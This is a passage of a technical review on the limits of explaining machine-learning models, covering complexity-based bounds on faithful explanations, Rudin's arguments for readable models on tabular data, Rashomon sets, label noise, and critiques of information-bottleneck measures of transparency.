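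A different counting argument does confirm this view for some functions. If the ten-dimensional cube is divided into 4^10 = 1,048,576 cells, each with either a bump 0.125 high or a dip 0.125 deep at its centre, there are 2^1,048,576 possible functions. Each can have L = 1, and no explanation can be within 0.1 of two of them, so most need an explanation of about a million bits. A high-dimensional model can therefore be extremely hard to describe, but whether a trained network is hard to describe depends on the function it has learnt.

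The number of bits an explanation needs also depends on the data. Rao shows that if the inputs occupy a set of lower dimension d_B, an explanation with an average error of δ needs at most on the order of (1/δ)^(d_B) log(1/δ) bits. If each input has 1,000 measurements but the inputs lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent is 10 instead of 1,000.

Local explanations, which describe a model only near one input, should be easier still. An explanation that is accurate everywhere is also accurate in each neighbourhood, so the best local explanation of a given complexity is never worse than the best global one. Rao also claims that a local explanation for a ball of radius r needs only about log(Lr/δ) bits. The proof works when r is at most δ/L, because the output then varies by no more than δ and a single number describes it. For larger balls, Rao divides the ball into about (Lr/δ)^d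 pieces and assumes that a short program can return the right value for each without storing the values. The bumps and dips show that this is not generally possible. The theorem therefore guarantees a short local explanation only where the model hardly changes and there is least to explain.

### Rao's trilemma for regulators

Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible explanation error. Regulators would have to limit the complexity of models, tolerate errors in explanations or stop requiring explanations that people can understand.

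The first part of the argument follows from the gap theorem. If K(f) is well above the complexity of the most complex function a person can grasp, no graspable explanation matches f everywhere. Rao adds that the error becomes non-negligible as the gap widens, but the paper doesn't establish this. The lower limit on the error is the smallest possible difference between the model's output and any other output, which doesn't depend on the size of the gap and is zero when outputs are real numbers. For a classifier, this limit is one wrong answer on one input, which may occur once in a trillion cases. The theorem therefore rules out exact explanations of very complex models, but leaves open whether simple explanations could be wrong so rarely that regulators would accept them.

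Rao applies the trilemma to Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to have "sufficient transparency" for users to interpret their output, and suggests that this requirement may be incompatible with keeping the systems accurate. It would be incompatible only if "sufficient" meant that explanations had to be exact or nearly exact. Rao also advises that a rule specify both how complex an explanation may be and how much error it may contain, and this advice doesn't depend on the missing step.

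### From the model's complexity to the world's

Rao starts from a complex model and never asks whether the task required one. Suzuki and Wang address that question. They prove that four conditions cannot all hold:

- the true relation between inputs and outputs is complex;
- the model performs well;
- people can understand the explanation;
- the explanation is completely faithful to the model's behaviour.

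Performance is the average log-loss, −log Q(y|x), where Q(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct output y for the input x. An explanation e is completely faithful if a fixed program, the interpreter, can use it to compute the model's output probabilities to any desired precision. Shortness is a proxy for how understandable an explanation is, since nobody can understand one that is too long to read. The complexity of the world is the average of C(y|x), the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x.

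Their central inequality holds for every model, input and output. If ℓ(e) is the length of the explanation in bits, then

−log₂ Q(y|x) + ℓ(e) + 2 log₂(ℓ(e) + 1) ≥ C(y|x) − c,

where the constant c depends on the interpreter but not on the model, the input or the output.

The proof describes a way to send y to someone who already has x. The sender first transmits the explanation, and the interpreter turns it into the model's probabilities for every possible output. The sender then transmits y in a code built from those probabilities, which takes −log₂ Q(y|x) bits plus at most four, and the receiver uses the same probabilities to decode it.

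The message and the decoding instructions together form a program that prints y from x. The shortest such program can't be longer than this one, so C(y|x) is at most the length of the explanation plus the log-loss, a logarithmic term and a constant. The logarithmic term is the number of bits needed to mark where the explanation ends, about 36 for an explanation of 300,000 bits. The constant covers the interpreter and the decoder.

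Averaging over inputs and outputs gives the result for the whole task. If the outputs are complex and the log-loss is low, a completely faithful explanation has to be long. The reasoning does not depend on neurons or layers, so it applies equally to any other kind of model, such as a decision tree or a list of rules. On this account, accuracy trades off against the length of an exact description.

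### One label and a million labels

For a single short output, the inequality constrains the explanation very little. A program can always print y by quoting it, so C(y|x) can't exceed the length of y by more than a constant. A label chosen from a thousand classes takes about 10 bits, far fewer than the interpreter and decoder counted in the constant c. Even for a long essay, the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the essay.

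A local explanation can also meet the definition trivially. If a model always gives the same output y for a certain input, the statement "for this input, the output is y" is completely faithful because it fixes all the model's probabilities there, but it gives no reason for the output. Suzuki and Wang note that one can add the network's internal activations to the output, so that an explanation has to account for them too. Even then, a complete printout of the activations would qualify.

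The inequality becomes useful for a large batch. One can treat a million inputs as one long input and their labels as one long output, with a single explanation of the model covering them all, so that the constant counts only once. Suppose the labels have a joint conditional complexity of 500,000 bits, and the model's log-loss on them adds up to 200,000 bits. Leaving aside the constant and the logarithmic term, a completely faithful explanation needs at least

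500,000 − 200,000 = 300,000 bits.

At 7 bits per ASCII character, that is about 43,000 characters. Suzuki and Wang cite a typical reading speed of 238 words a minute and an average of 4.6 characters a word, so ordinary prose of this length would take about 40 minutes to read. The explanation in this example is long, but a person could get through it. The weights of a small language model with seven billion parameters take 28 billion bits at 4 bits each, which would take about seven years to read day and night on Suzuki and Wang's figures. The weights, together with the code that runs them, are a completely faithful explanation, so the shortest one can't be longer than that. For a real model, the theorem therefore leaves a very wide range of possible lengths for the shortest explanation.

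A larger batch does not raise the minimum indefinitely. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) gives a theorem for any computable distribution P:

H(P) ≤ average complexity ≤ H(P) + K(P),

with the upper limit holding up to a constant. Here K(P) is the length of the shortest program that computes the probabilities. The same reasoning works when the inputs are known in advance. If one fixed rule generates the labels, their average joint complexity is at most the noise in them plus the complexity of the rule. The model's average log-loss is at least the noise. Subtracting one from the other leaves at most K(P), however many labels the batch contains.

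The batch example therefore assumes its own conclusion. If its figures are averages, the noise is at most 200,000 bits, so the rule behind the labels must take about 300,000 bits or more to write down. Only a complex rule can make a long explanation necessary. If the rule fit on two pages and the labels were very noisy, the joint complexity would grow with every label, but so would the log-loss of even the best model, and a two-page explanation would still be enough.

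Suzuki and Wang use complexity rather than entropy because log-loss alone is always at least as large as the entropy of the labels, so an inequality based on entropy would give no information about the length of the explanation. The two measures can differ enormously. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) observes that a source with only two possible messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, however complex each message is. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* notes that the measures differ greatly only when the distribution itself is complex. If a source always emits the same random-looking string of a million bits, its entropy is zero, but any program that computes its probabilities has to contain the string.

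Even the complexity of the rule can overstate how much accuracy a model must lose to be transparent. Suzuki and Wang prove that a model with an explanation clearly shorter than the rule can't reach the lowest possible log-loss, but it can come arbitrarily close. They start with a simple distribution and move a tiny amount of probability from one output to another whose description is extremely long. The new distribution is complex because comparing it with the original reveals that long description, but the original predicts almost as well. Complexity that noticeably affects predictions is what makes a good model hard to explain.

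Whether real tasks have that much relevant complexity is a separate, empirical question. Compressing data gives only an upper limit on C(y|x), but the argument needs a lower limit. Suzuki and Wang infer that language is complex from the poor performance of text generation before large language models. They call this a hypothesis and accept that calculation can't confirm it. The earlier poor results are evidence that short programs for the task are hard to find, which is weaker than evidence that none exist.

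### What the reader already knows

The constant c can be large. In Suzuki and Wang's proof, it includes three times the length of the interpreter, so a 100,000-bit interpreter would reduce the minimum in the batch example from 300,000 bits to zero. The factor of three comes from a loose estimate of a logarithm. A tighter estimate reduces the factor to one and adds a logarithmic term, which would raise the minimum to about 200,000 bits.

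The remaining overhead is real, because the interpreter represents what the reader already knows. That includes a language, years of schooling and many facts about the world, which surely come to far more than 100,000 bits. A radiologist can understand the phrase "ground-glass opacity" immediately, while a layperson may need several pages and some pictures. In the extreme case, the interpreter already contains a copy of the network, and a single character that means "that one" is a completely faithful explanation. It teaches the reader nothing, but it satisfies the theorem because the constant is large enough to cover the whole network.

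One could instead measure the complexity of the labels given what the reader already knows. The constant would then be small, but the complexity would also be lower, so the minimum would cover only the part of the model that is new to that reader. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) similarly divides the description length of an explanation into an objective part, for the structure of the model, and a subjective part, for interpreting its components.

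The theorem still has some value despite the constant. The interpreter is fixed before anyone chooses the task or the model, so for any given reader, a sufficiently complex world will exceed what the constant can account for. But the theorem gives no figure for a particular person and a particular network.

### Explanations that are only partly faithful

Suzuki and Wang conclude that developers should give up complete faithfulness to keep performance and short explanations. Their theorem covers only completely faithful explanations, and they leave measuring partial faithfulness to future work. But their inequality has a consequence for one common kind of partially faithful explanation, a simpler model that imitates the original.

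An explanation of this kind is completely faithful to the simpler model, so the inequality applies to that model's log-loss. In the batch example, if the explanation is 50,000 bits long, or about 7,000 characters, the simpler model must have a log-loss of at least 450,000 bits, again leaving aside the constant, compared with 200,000 for the original. If the labels are yes-or-no, and each model is equally confident about every label and right as often as its confidence implies, the original is right about 97% of the time and the simpler model at most about 91%. An explanation one-sixth as long would then describe a model that makes about three times as many mistakes. That drop in accuracy might be acceptable for a general overview of the original model, but not for checking its individual decisions.

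Other partial explanations make a claim about the model without imitating it. The short statement "This model never uses the applicant's postcode" may be exactly true of a network with billions of weights. It leaves most of the model's behaviour undescribed, but the inequality sets no minimum length for true statements of this kind. Suzuki and Wang advise institutions to assume that "AI explanations will continue to be unfaithful", which doesn't distinguish incomplete explanations from false ones. Their theorem shows that a short explanation of a sufficiently complex model must leave something out or get something wrong, but not that it must mislead anyone about the question they asked.

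### Why short is not the same as clear

The theorems do limit exact explanations. No exact description of a model's behaviour can be shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour, and if accurate prediction requires a complex rule, every accurate model must contain most of that complexity. Changing the format of the explanation can't avoid this limit. Suzuki and Wang consider an explanation that is long but regular, such as "01" repeated a million times, which anyone can understand. One line of code can replace it, so a regular explanation counts as a short one, and the theorem rules out both together.

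An explanation can meet the limit without being clear. A short program could play perfect chess by trying every possible continuation to the end of the game, given an astronomical amount of time. It would be a brief and exact explanation of a perfect player, but nobody could follow its calculations or learn why one move is better than another. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, which Suzuki and Wang list as a limitation. They note that language models and image generators reuse their parameters many times, so the calculation is much longer than the list of parameters.

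The shortest program is also likely to be hard to read. Any pattern left in it would make a shorter program possible, so it looks like random digits. Readable writing repeats itself, gives examples and names its parts, all of which add length. An exact explanation that people could follow would therefore usually be longer than the minimum in the theorems, and how much longer depends on the reader.

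## The view that there is no general trade-off

The complexity theorems apply only where accurate prediction requires a complicated rule. Cynthia Rudin, Lesia Semenova and their colleagues argue that many practical problems don't require one. On those problems, a readable model can be as accurate as any black box, meaning a model that is too complicated for people to follow or that its owner keeps secret. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She argues this most strongly for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age, income and past arrests.

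Rudin also thinks the myth does harm. Researchers who expect readable models to be worse don't try to build them, and companies that charge for each prediction profit from secrecy. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that told entrants to build a black box for predicting loan defaults and explain it afterwards. Rudin reports that readable models performed as well as black boxes on FICO's data. One of them, an additive model that sums a separate contribution from each input, won a prize. She suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker rule would require sellers of black boxes to report how well readable methods do on the same task.

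### Comparisons on tabular data

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict re-arrest from more than 130 factors. A program called CORELS found a list of three rules for the same task. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list and COMPAS have similar rates of false alarms and missed cases. The list also needs fewer inputs, so clerical mistakes are less likely. If each of 130 entries on a form has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms contain at least one error.

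CORELS searches for the rule list that minimises

share of training examples misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ = 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 1% of the examples. The sum resembles a description length, with one term for the model and one for its errors, but the analyst chooses λ instead of deriving it from a code.

However, COMPAS is not very representative of deep networks. Experts designed it without machine learning, and Rudin believes people could understand it if its owner published it. The comparison shows that COMPAS's secrecy and 130 factors did not make it more accurate, but a better black box might still be. Rudin also cites studies in which readable machine-learning methods predicted re-arrest about as well as standard ones.

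In her work on New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed data set. By reading the models, the team found errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly, a benefit that a benchmark with fixed data can't measure. The most accurate models the team found were sparse ones built in this way.

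Recent tests on tabular data mostly find that transparency reduces accuracy only slightly. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) measured AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A black box reached 0.917 and an additive model 0.900, so the additive model put about a fifth more pairs in the wrong order. *Improving Explanations* asked people how well they understood each input, then kept the five most understandable of the ten most predictive inputs. Compared with keeping the five most predictive, this changed balanced accuracy by between −1.5 and +0.2 percentage points in four tests on two data sets. In *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (2025), which predicts the emotions that music conveys, a readable model had about the same error as black boxes, and a lower error than they had after an adversarial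 attack.

How much accuracy a readable model loses depends on the pattern it has to fit. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when the label depends on combinations of many inputs, but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly with small data sets. Suppose Y = 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. Each coin alone carries 0 bits of information about Y, and the two together carry 1 bit. An additive model trained on log-loss gives every case a probability of one half, while the readable rule "exactly one head" is always right. A poor result from one kind of readable model therefore doesn't show that every readable model would fail.

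The same paper reports that boosted decision trees, which are also hard to read, generally outperform deep networks on tabular data. Because deep networks have no special advantage on such data, the fact that a readable model can match them there is limited evidence about the tasks people use deep networks for.

### The Rashomon set

Rudin explains these results by the number of good models. Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect", after the film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes, for data that many different models fit about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a class of models F as

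{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ },

where L is the loss on the training data, f* is the best model in the class and θ is a small tolerance. The Rashomon ratio is the share of F that falls in this set. If the set is large and varied, they argue, it probably contains a simple model.

One of their theorems makes this precise by treating the simple models as a random sample from the complex class. If the ratio is r, the probability that a sample of k models contains none from the set is about (1 − r)^k. With r = 1% and 500 simple models, this probability is less than 1%.

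Real ratios are far smaller. Semenova and her co-authors estimated them for 38 tabular data sets, using decision trees of depth seven and a tolerance of five percentage points. The ratios they call large were around 10⁻³⁹ or 10⁻⁴⁰. Singling out a good model takes −log₂ r bits, or about 130 bits here, so a random sample would need more than 2^130 models to be likely to include one. With twenty yes-or-no inputs, there are far fewer full decision trees of depth four, at most about 2^81, even though each already contains 15 questions.

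The size of the set therefore can't explain by itself why small trees often do well. Short rules must fit these data better than randomly chosen models do. Rudin wanted a technical argument about classes of functions that didn't assume nature is simple, but some such assumption seems necessary. Semenova and her co-authors accept that random sampling is artificial, and offer another theorem that assumes the loss changes smoothly and every model in the set has a simple model close to it. The theorem depends mainly on the second assumption. For functions of d inputs, one approximation result they cite guarantees an error proportional to N^(−1/d) from N constant pieces. With ten inputs, halving that guaranteed error takes 1,024 times as many pieces.

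Their experiments offer more direct support. They ran five algorithms, from logistic regression to random forests, on all 38 data sets. Wherever the ratio was large, the algorithms' training accuracies agreed to within about five points, and the models also did well on new data. Agreement between algorithms can thus be an easy-to-check hint that a readable model is worth searching for. It is only a hint because the algorithms sometimes agreed when the ratio was small, and because five points is a loose standard, since a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90% doubles the errors.

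For very flexible models, one version of the ratio stops depending on the task. This version counts distinct sets of predictions on the n training examples instead of counting models. Once a class can produce every possible labelling, Semenova and colleagues prove that the ratio is at most

2^(−n(1 − H(θ))),

where H(θ) is the entropy of a coin with bias θ. For 1,000 examples and θ = 5%, the limit is 2^(−714), whatever the labels are. If a network is large enough to memorise any labels, this ratio can't indicate whether the task has a simple solution.

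Having many good models also affects what a reader learns from any one of them. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that additive models with similar accuracy can show quite different patterns, and asks which of them suits a given user. Rudin considers this choice an advantage, since experts can pick the model they find clearest. John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, urges caution about calling such models interpretable, because the data may not determine their parts. If two columns of a table are always equal, for example, an additive model can attribute their effect to either one without changing any predictions, so a graph of one column's effect can look clear even though the data don't determine it.

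### Why noise favours simple models

Large Rashomon sets are common in medicine, lending and criminal justice. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) attribute this to noise in the labels. For example, whether someone commits a crime within two years depends partly on chance events that databases don't record, such as finding a job.

Suppose each label flips with probability ρ, below one half. A model with error e on the clean labels then has error

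e′ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e

on the noisy ones. If e is 5% and ρ is 20%, the error becomes 23%, and the variance of the loss, e′(1 − e′), rises from 0.048 to 0.177. The square root of this variance appears in a bound on the generalisation gap, and the term containing it nearly doubles. An analyst who tests models on held-out data notices the wider gap and switches to a simpler class. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is close to the best.

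Semenova and her co-authors tested these steps separately. When they added noise to four data sets, cross-validation selected shallower decision trees. On 14 data sets, the Rashomon ratio fell as tree depth increased from one to seven. On 12 data sets, the average number of nearly optimal trees rose as they flipped more of the labels, up to a quarter. They acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments rather than tight bounds.

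The formula for e′ also shows that noise multiplies the difference in accuracy between any two models by 1 − 2ρ. A black box that is four points more accurate than a transparent model on clean labels is only two points more accurate when a quarter of the labels flip.

Noise also limits how much anyone can learn. If the two labels are equally common and the input determines the clean label, the information about the noisy label is

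I(X;Y) = 1 − H(ρ).

This is 0.531 bits when 10% of labels flip and 0.189 bits when 25% do. Semenova and her co-authors cite estimates of 8% to 38.5% for label noise in real data sets, which would correspond to 0.60 down to 0.04 bits. A thousand labels with 25% noise therefore carry at most 189 bits about the rule behind them. No learner can reliably use those labels to identify a rule that takes 1,000 bits to specify, unless it starts with most of the information about the rule. A random forest trained on them may take millions of bits to store, but few of those bits can be information about the rule that came from the labels.

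The limit rises with the amount of data. Ten million labels with the same noise can carry 1.89 million bits, which is enough for a very complicated rule. Since e′ rises whenever e does, the best classifier for the clean labels is also the best for the noisy ones. Noise therefore favours simple models mainly when examples are scarce relative to the complexity of the rule.

### Interpretability as a restriction on the learner

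Dziugaite and colleagues restrict a learner from all the available models, H, to the interpretable ones, H_I, which people must pick out without using the training examples. To work out whether this raises or lowers accuracy, they split the risk of the learned model h into two parts:

R(h) = R*(H) + [R(h) − R*(H)].

The approximation error R*(H) is the lowest risk of any model in the class. The estimation error, in brackets, is the extra risk from choosing a model using limited data. Subtracting the unavoidable error due to label noise from the total would give the excess risk, but would not change the comparison between H and H_I.

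The result depends on whether the approximation error rises by more than the estimation error falls, as these invented figures illustrate:

| Situation | Approximation error, H and H_I | Estimation error, H and H_I | Total risk, H and H_I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much data, no good readable model | 5% and 9% | 0.2% and 0.1% | 5.2% and 9.1% |
| Much data, a good readable model | 5% and 5% | 0.2% and 0.1% | 5.2% and 5.1% |
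| Little data, no good readable model | 5% and 9% | 8% and 2% | 13% and 11% |

The top and bottom rows could describe the same task, so a finding of no trade-off on a small data set may not hold with more data.

Restricting H to the readable models in H_I can also raise both kinds of error. Estimation error usually shrinks in proportion to √(C/m), where C measures the capacity of the class and m is the number of examples. If the best model in the class makes almost no mistakes, the error can shrink in proportion to C/m, which is much faster. With 10,000 examples and capacities of 100 for H and 10 for H_I, ignoring constants, the estimation error is 1% for H if its best model is nearly perfect, and about 3% for H_I if no readable model is. Tasks with clean labels and complicated rules are therefore the least favourable for readable models.

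One of their worked examples shows a cost in computation instead of accuracy. Suppose a bank refuses a loan if "A and B, or C and D, or E and F" holds, where each letter is a yes-or-no condition. This is a three-term formula in disjunctive normal form, and most people could follow it. An equivalent formula joins eight clauses with "and": "A or C or E", "A or C or F" and so on, each taking one condition from each pair. In general,

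A₁ ∨ A₂ ∨ A₃ equals the conjunction of (u ∨ v ∨ w) over all u in A₁, v in A₂ and w in A₃.

A learner can treat every possible triplet as a new input and look for a single conjunction of them, which is computationally easy when some formula fits the data perfectly. One hundred original inputs produce 200³, or eight million, triplets. But no efficient algorithm can always learn the rule in its short form unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

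The long and short formulas agree on every input, so the short, readable one is just as accurate. It also needs fewer examples, because the number guaranteed to be enough grows with 3n for the short formula and n³ for the long one, where n is the number of input variables. But the short formula is hard to find. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* reported a milder form of this difficulty in a comparison of 16 readable methods on 216 data sets, where methods that explicitly sought sparse models took significantly longer to train.

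The restricted-learner model leaves out Rudin's experience with the electrical grid. It holds the data and the available models fixed, but her team used what they learned from one model to improve the data for the next.

### Do these results reach images and language?

Rudin agrees that the choice of algorithm matters more for images and speech, where the inputs are raw pixels and sound. Semenova and her co-authors warn that their estimates from decision trees may not apply to images. Crook and colleagues argue that simple models probably can't learn some of the patterns there. For decades, researchers designed features by hand for image recognition and language, but performance remained inadequate until deep networks learned their own features. People easily recognise a face or a grammatical sentence but have struggled to express that knowledge in terms of pixels or fragments of words.

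In terms of the restricted-learner model, requiring a fully readable model reduces accuracy on these tasks, because every known class of such models has a large approximation error and data are plentiful. The noise argument does little to change this. The next word is often uncertain, so each example reveals little about the rules of language, but large language models train on trillions of words.

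Rudin defines readability differently for each domain. She describes a network for identifying birds that compares parts of a new photograph with parts of its training photographs, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow. It adds up the similarities to reach its answer, so the comparisons are part of the calculation rather than an explanation added afterwards. Networks of this kind have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were adapted from. However, a deep network still computes the features that determine whether two patches count as similar. The classifier is therefore only partly readable, but it shows that some transparency is possible with little loss of accuracy.

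Another compromise is to divide the inputs between two models. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) studies hybrids in which a readable model handles simple cases and passes complicated ones to a black box. Passing on more cases makes such a hybrid more accurate but less interpretable.

Decades of failure are good evidence that readable models for images and language are hard to find, but they don't prove that none exists, and Crook and colleagues' definition of the trade-off requires the loss to be unavoidable. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) suggests that making a readable model equally accurate often takes specialist work, because the model needs a great deal of subject knowledge built in. Rudin accepts this extra work for high-stakes decisions, where she thinks an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. Her argument is persuasive for bail and credit, where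 experts already know which facts might matter, but it gives less guidance for images and language, where nobody has been able to list the features a readable model should use.

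## The view that mutual information cannot see what matters

Comparing the transparency of two networks requires a way to measure it. Proponents of the bottleneck view suggest using I(X;T), the number of bits a layer keeps about its input, and I(T;Y), the number it keeps about the label. Critics reply that I(X;T) is usually infinite or constant in ordinary networks, so it can't track changes during training. Their deeper objection is that a person's ability to read a layer depends on how the layer stores information, which neither quantity measures.

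### Infinite or constant information

An ordinary trained network always gives the same activations for the same input, so H(T|X) is zero and I(X;T) equals the entropy of the activations. Suppose the input is drawn uniformly from the real numbers between 0 and 1, and a neuron outputs half of it. Each further decimal digit of the output provides about 3.3 more bits about the input. The output has infinitely many digits, so I(X;T) is infinite.

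In *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Amjad and Geiger (2018) prove that I(X;T) is also infinite in deep networks for almost every choice of weights. Their theorem assumes that the inputs have a continuous distribution and that the activation function, which turns a neuron's summed input into its output, always has a positive slope. Narrowing the layer does not make I(X;T) finite, because even a single neuron can hold unlimited bits.

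A data set contains finitely many inputs, so H(X) is finite, and I(X;T) equals H(X) unless two different inputs produce exactly the same activations. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) point out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that this almost never happens with activation functions of this kind. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's networks had 4,096 equally likely inputs, so in exact arithmetic every layer kept all 12 bits throughout training. The fall in I(X;T) that they plotted therefore can't have been a fall in mutual information.

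Rectified linear units, which output zero whenever their summed input is negative, are an exception because they can merge inputs. But on a finite data set, I(X;T) changes only when two inputs merge or separate, and a small change to the weights usually causes neither. Amjad and Geiger conclude that the bottleneck objective has zero gradient almost everywhere, so gradient methods can't minimise it directly.

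None of this applies to networks with internal noise, such as those of Alemi and colleagues, where I(X;T) is finite and changes smoothly. Amjad and Geiger accept that such networks perform well, but they attribute this to the noise and to the bounds that replace the mutual information terms, rather than to the bottleneck principle itself.

### How bin width sets the answer

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby obtained changing values of mutual information by binning, which means dividing each neuron's range into intervals and recording only which interval an activation falls in. Goldfeld and colleagues explain the effect with a single neuron, T = tanh(wX + b), whose output lies between −1 and 1. The input X takes four values, −3, −1, 1 and 3, and only 3 has the positive label. Training increases w and keeps b near −2.3w, so the steep part of the curve lies between 1 and 3.

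If the four inputs are equally likely, T carries exactly 2 bits about X for any w above zero, but the binned estimate depends on the bin width. At w = 0.5 the activations are −0.990, −0.929, −0.572 and 0.336. Bins of width 0.5, starting at −1, group the first three together and give an estimate of 0.811 bits. Bins of width 0.1 group only the first two and give 1.5 bits. Bins of width 0.01 separate all four and give 2 bits.

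| Bin width | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 2 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.811 bits | 0.811 bits | 0.811 bits | 0.811 bits |
| 0.5 | 1.5 bits | 0.811 bits | 0.811 bits | 0.811 bits |
| 0.1 | 2 bits | 1.5 bits | 0.811 bits | 0.811 bits |
| 0.01 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1.5 bits | 0.811 bits |
| no bins | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |

An analyst using bins of width 0.5 would report that compression happened early in training. With bins of width 0.01 it would seem to happen late, and with bins of width 1 it would not happen at all. A computer's rounding acts like extremely narrow bins. At w = 5, the activations for −3 and −1 differ from −1 by less than a standard 32-bit number can record, so the computer itself merges them.

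Adding noise to the activations has much the same effect as binning. Goldfeld and colleagues gave the neuron Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The information rose as the four activations moved apart, then fell in two steps as the flat end of the tanh curve squeezed three of them together. With much more noise, those three were never distinguishable, and the information only rose.

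They conclude that binning measures clustering, or how tightly the activations bunch together. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, illustrates this with 512 data points that form four clusters, one for each class. The estimate of I(X;T) is about 2 bits if each cluster has its own bin, close to 0 if one bin holds nearly everything, and about 9 bits if nearly every point has its own bin. Shrinking the activations works like widening the bins. In a network of rectified linear units, halving all the activations in a layer and doubling the weights applied to them would leave the network's outputs unchanged but could lower the estimate.

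Binned estimates can violate the data-processing inequality, because a later layer can separate points that shared a bin in an earlier one. In wide layers they may also miss clustering. Goldfeld and colleagues used two bins per neuron on a network that classifies handwritten digits, and the estimate stayed near its maximum of 13.3 bits for 10,000 images in every layer throughout training. With two bins each, 128 neurons have 2^128 possible patterns, so two images rarely share one.

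Clustering is still a real property of networks. Goldfeld and colleagues trained networks to classify digits with slight noise in every hidden layer, and found that these networks made about as many errors as noiseless ones and learned similar representations. Shwartz-Ziv, who defends the bottleneck view, also treats such networks as a good proxy for ordinary ones. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) calls I(X;T) "vacuous" in deterministic networks but considers the observed compression meaningful. However, the objection removes the theory's support for that observation, because the bottleneck theorems concern mutual information, not distances between activations. Andrew Saxe and colleagues had separately run experiments that cast doubt on whether compression is needed for generalisation.

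### When every input has one correct label

A second difficulty remains even when someone can compute mutual information exactly. In many classification tasks each input has a single correct label, so Y is a function of X. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, show that the bottleneck curve then loses its gradual bend. By the data-processing inequality, T can't carry more information about the label than about the input, and it can't carry more than the label's entropy. The best representations reach whichever limit is lower:

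I(T;Y) = min(I(X;T), H(Y)).

Each bit kept about the input yields one bit about the label until the label is fully known, and none after that. The best representation therefore copies the label when a bit about the label counts for more than a bit about the input (β above 1), and is empty when it counts for less. Varying β therefore doesn't trace out the curve. Kolchinsky and colleagues fix this by squaring I(X;T), so that each extra bit adds a larger penalty than the one before and different values of β select different points.

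The representations at those points may still be useless. A representation can reach any point on the sloping part by copying the label with probability α and otherwise outputting a fixed value. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common classes of photograph, so that H(Y) is 9.97 bits. A representation that gives the exact class 90% of the time and a fixed blank the rest of the time carries 8.97 bits about the input and 8.97 bits about the label. Merging the classes into 500 pairs gives the same two values, so mutual information does not distinguish random blanks from a grouping of the classes.

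Mutual information also doesn't distinguish good groupings of inputs from bad ones. Kolchinsky and colleagues note that one would expect a useful summary to merge border collies with golden retrievers before merging them with teapots. In the bottleneck method, two inputs are alike only if they imply similar probabilities for the label. Photographs of a collie, a retriever and a teapot each imply a different label with certainty, so all three are equally far apart.

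In their experiment on handwritten digits, one network with the squared objective put the digit 1 in one cluster, 7 in another and the remaining eight digits in a third. Other runs grouped the digits differently. There are 45 ways to choose which two digits get their own clusters, and if all ten digits are equally common, each choice yields 0.922 bits.

Kolchinsky and colleagues also show that if a network classifies every training example correctly, all of its layers must hold the full H(Y) bits of information about the labels. Later layers may discard more of the input, but they can't lose information about the labels in the process, contrary to the trade-off Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had proposed. The result doesn't apply to Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's own task, because its labels were noisy.

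These caveats apply to most image data sets. If each photograph occurs once, with one label, the label is a function of the input in the training data, even if annotators would disagree about it. If the relationship departs from a fixed rule by a small amount ε, the caveats still hold to within order −ε log ε. They apply much less in medicine or lending, where outcomes are uncertain. Recording annotators' disagreements could also reduce the problem for images, since people probably confuse collies with retrievers more often than with teapots.

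The bottleneck objective favours a T that is a copy of the label, because no representation can be more compressed without losing accuracy. This is also the worst case for transparency, since a person cannot tell from a layer that records only "border collie" which parts of the photograph led to that answer.

### Scrambling a readable code

The objection that matters most for transparency also applies to noisy networks and noisy labels. Suppose a layer has 20 units that are each on or off, and each unit stands for a named concept, such as "has fur". The layer has 2^20, or about a million, possible patterns. A random table then replaces each pattern with another, never using the same replacement twice. In the resulting layer, S, no single unit stands for anything.

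Since S is computable from T, the data-processing inequality gives I(X;S) ≤ I(X;T). The table can also be inverted, so T is computable from S and I(X;T) ≤ I(X;S). Hence I(X;S) = I(X;T), and the same argument gives I(S;Y) = I(T;Y). Any formula that uses only a layer's mutual information with X and with Y therefore gives the readable layer and the scrambled one the same score, so it cannot measure transparency. This includes the bottleneck objective at every value of β.

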